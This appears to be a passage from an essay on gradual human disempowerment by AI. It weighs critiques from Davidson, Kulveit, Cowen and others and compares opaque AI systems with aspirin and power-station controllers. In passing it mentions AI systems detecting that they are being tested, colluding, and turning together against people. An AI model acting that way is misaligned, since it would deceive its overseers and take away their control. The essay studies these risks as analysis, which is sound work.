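Tom Davidson, who also worked on the simulation of explosive growth, gives the most detailed criticism in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but argues that some would still own the companies and data centres. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax what AI systems earned. He doesn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. He therefore expects a few people to end up with most of the power, unless the AI systems work against human interests. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

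Kulveit replied that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control of it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. A reader objected that the way British kings lost their power was closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual one. Parliament's side fought Charles I and beheaded him, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen.

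*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later essay by Kulveit, addresses the objection that one institution can rescue another. Today, states can regulate companies, culture can influence states, and wealth can shape culture. But states, companies and culture may all come to need people less at the same time. Asking the state for protection from companies that no longer need workers works only while the state still needs its citizens.

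It may make little difference to someone without wealth or public office whether AI systems or a few dozen people hold the power. But the remedies differ, because making AI behave better would not stop its owners from keeping the gains.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, so in its scenario society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. People who saw themselves losing influence would presumably strike, sue or vote for someone who promised to stop it. Some already resist AI's physical expansion by opposing new data centres.

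But resistance also carries risks. Jedlička expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, and Christiano listed conflict between states among the shocks that could weaken human control. A backlash might slow the handover of work to AI, or it might create the kind of disorder in which losing track of what AI systems do is most dangerous.

### Were people ever in control?

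The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Kulveit and colleagues in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) by asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Nobody has ever understood a whole economy, and most people couldn't explain how a warehouse works. If people have managed with so little understanding, having slightly less might not matter.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of how an economy works without anyone understanding all of it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a particular machine, customer or place. Nobody could collect it all, but prices let people act on one another's knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for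 tin.

Hayek's argument is a strong answer to the claim that an economy is safe only if someone understands all of it, but it is less helpful on whether anyone needs to understand the parts. In his account, someone on the spot knows the machine or the customer. A neural network buying the tin can respond to the price as well as a human buyer could, and perhaps better. But its owner may not know whether it bought less because of the price or because of some quirk in last month's data, and the price system doesn't supply that knowledge.

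Doctors have long used drugs that no one understood. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but it was not until 1971 that the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still don't fully agree on how they work. Patients were much better off with these drugs than if doctors had waited for an explanation.

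Doctors could rely on experience with aspirin because a tablet behaves much the same from one year to the next. An AI system may change with an update, and it may detect that it is being tested. Even aspirin had been in use for eighty years before researchers linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children. A system that no one fully understands can be well worth using, but it may still have a rare and serious fault despite a long good record.

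A common reply is that each part of the economy used to have someone who understood it and could answer questions about it. You may not know why the warehouse keeps heavy pots near the door, but the manager can tell you. In the world Christiano expects, there may be no such person left to ask.

Before AI, people could explain how many machines and written procedures worked. An engineer can explain why a heating valve opened to 45%, and an accountant can justify a line in a tax calculation. Markets were harder to explain. Investigators could question traders and read their records, but they still took almost five months to reconstruct the Flash Crash. Skilled judgement was also harder to explain. In an experiment from the 1970s, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. They talked about quality, and none of them mentioned the position.

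Being able to question someone also doesn't help if those in charge ignore the answers, as the Australian government ignored Robodebt's critics.

So the reply exaggerates how well people understood the old economy. Yet even when buyers can't explain their judgement, those at different firms have different habits and blind spots, so one buyer's odd idea about tin seldom spreads quickly to the rest. If the firms rent the same AI model, one update may give them all the same odd idea. People also know a good deal about how other people fail. They know a buyer may be careless on a Friday afternoon or favour a friend's company, and they can watch for it.

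Cowen argued that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against him, but that societies hardly ever unite in that way. He doubted that Chinese and American AI systems would collude much with each other, and expected lasting checks and balances. That expectation is reasonable if many independent groups build and own AI. It is less convincing where most firms rent AI from the same few suppliers, because copies of one model can behave alike without colluding.

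### What if every simple controller failed?

A system's failure can be disastrous even when people understand the system. During Christiano's talk, someone in the audience said that a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid went out now, and Christiano found this plausible. An audience member then pointed out that it would also be dangerous if every PID controller failed at once. Those devices are simple and well understood, so it isn't obvious why opaque systems deserve special concern.

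Christiano accepted the point and said one could imagine something similar about cars. He found it unsurprising that it would be a catastrophe if some vital technology failed all at once. The striking claim in his talk was that a particular class of AI systems might have a reason to turn together against people.

The objection is still useful because it separates how much people depend on a system from how little they understand it:

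| | People can explain it | No one can fully explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Much depends on it** | PID controllers in a power station | A neural network that orders all of a firm's stock |
| **Little depends on it** | A table of postage prices | A language model that sends gardening tips |

Losing a power station's controllers is dangerous, but people know a lot about how they could fail. Sensors and valves wear out at different times, so millions of controllers are unlikely to break down together by chance. A cyberattack or a faulty update could affect many at once, but engineers can prepare for that because they know what each controller should do. They can also turn some valves by hand while they repair a controller, and the controller won't learn to get around the repair.

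With the stock network, the firm doesn't know in advance what would make it fail, and may take longer to put it right. A rough estimate of the yearly damage is:

*orders affected = failures per year × days to recover × orders per day*

The firm orders £300,000 of stock a month, or about £10,000 a day. Suppose its old reordering rule goes wrong twice a year and someone fixes it within a day each time. That affects £20,000 of orders a year. The network goes wrong only once a year, but engineers need ten days to retrain and test it, so the failure affects £100,000 of orders. If the firm has kept the old rule and can switch back to it within a day, it depends less on the network and the failure affects only £10,000 of orders, even though the firm understands the network no better than before.

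A spare system helps only if someone notices that the main one has failed. Empty shelves are easy to spot, but if no one understands the network, it might order 3% too much of everything for years, and a spare wouldn't prevent that waste. An employee who still used the old rule now and then could compare its orders with the network's and would have some chance of finding the excess.

Dependence also doesn't have to end in a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about gradual delegation, and counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, a society that ran on opaque systems but could still replace them would not be permanently disempowered. But a society can lose that ability without anyone deciding to give it up, as staff retire and companies delete old programs.
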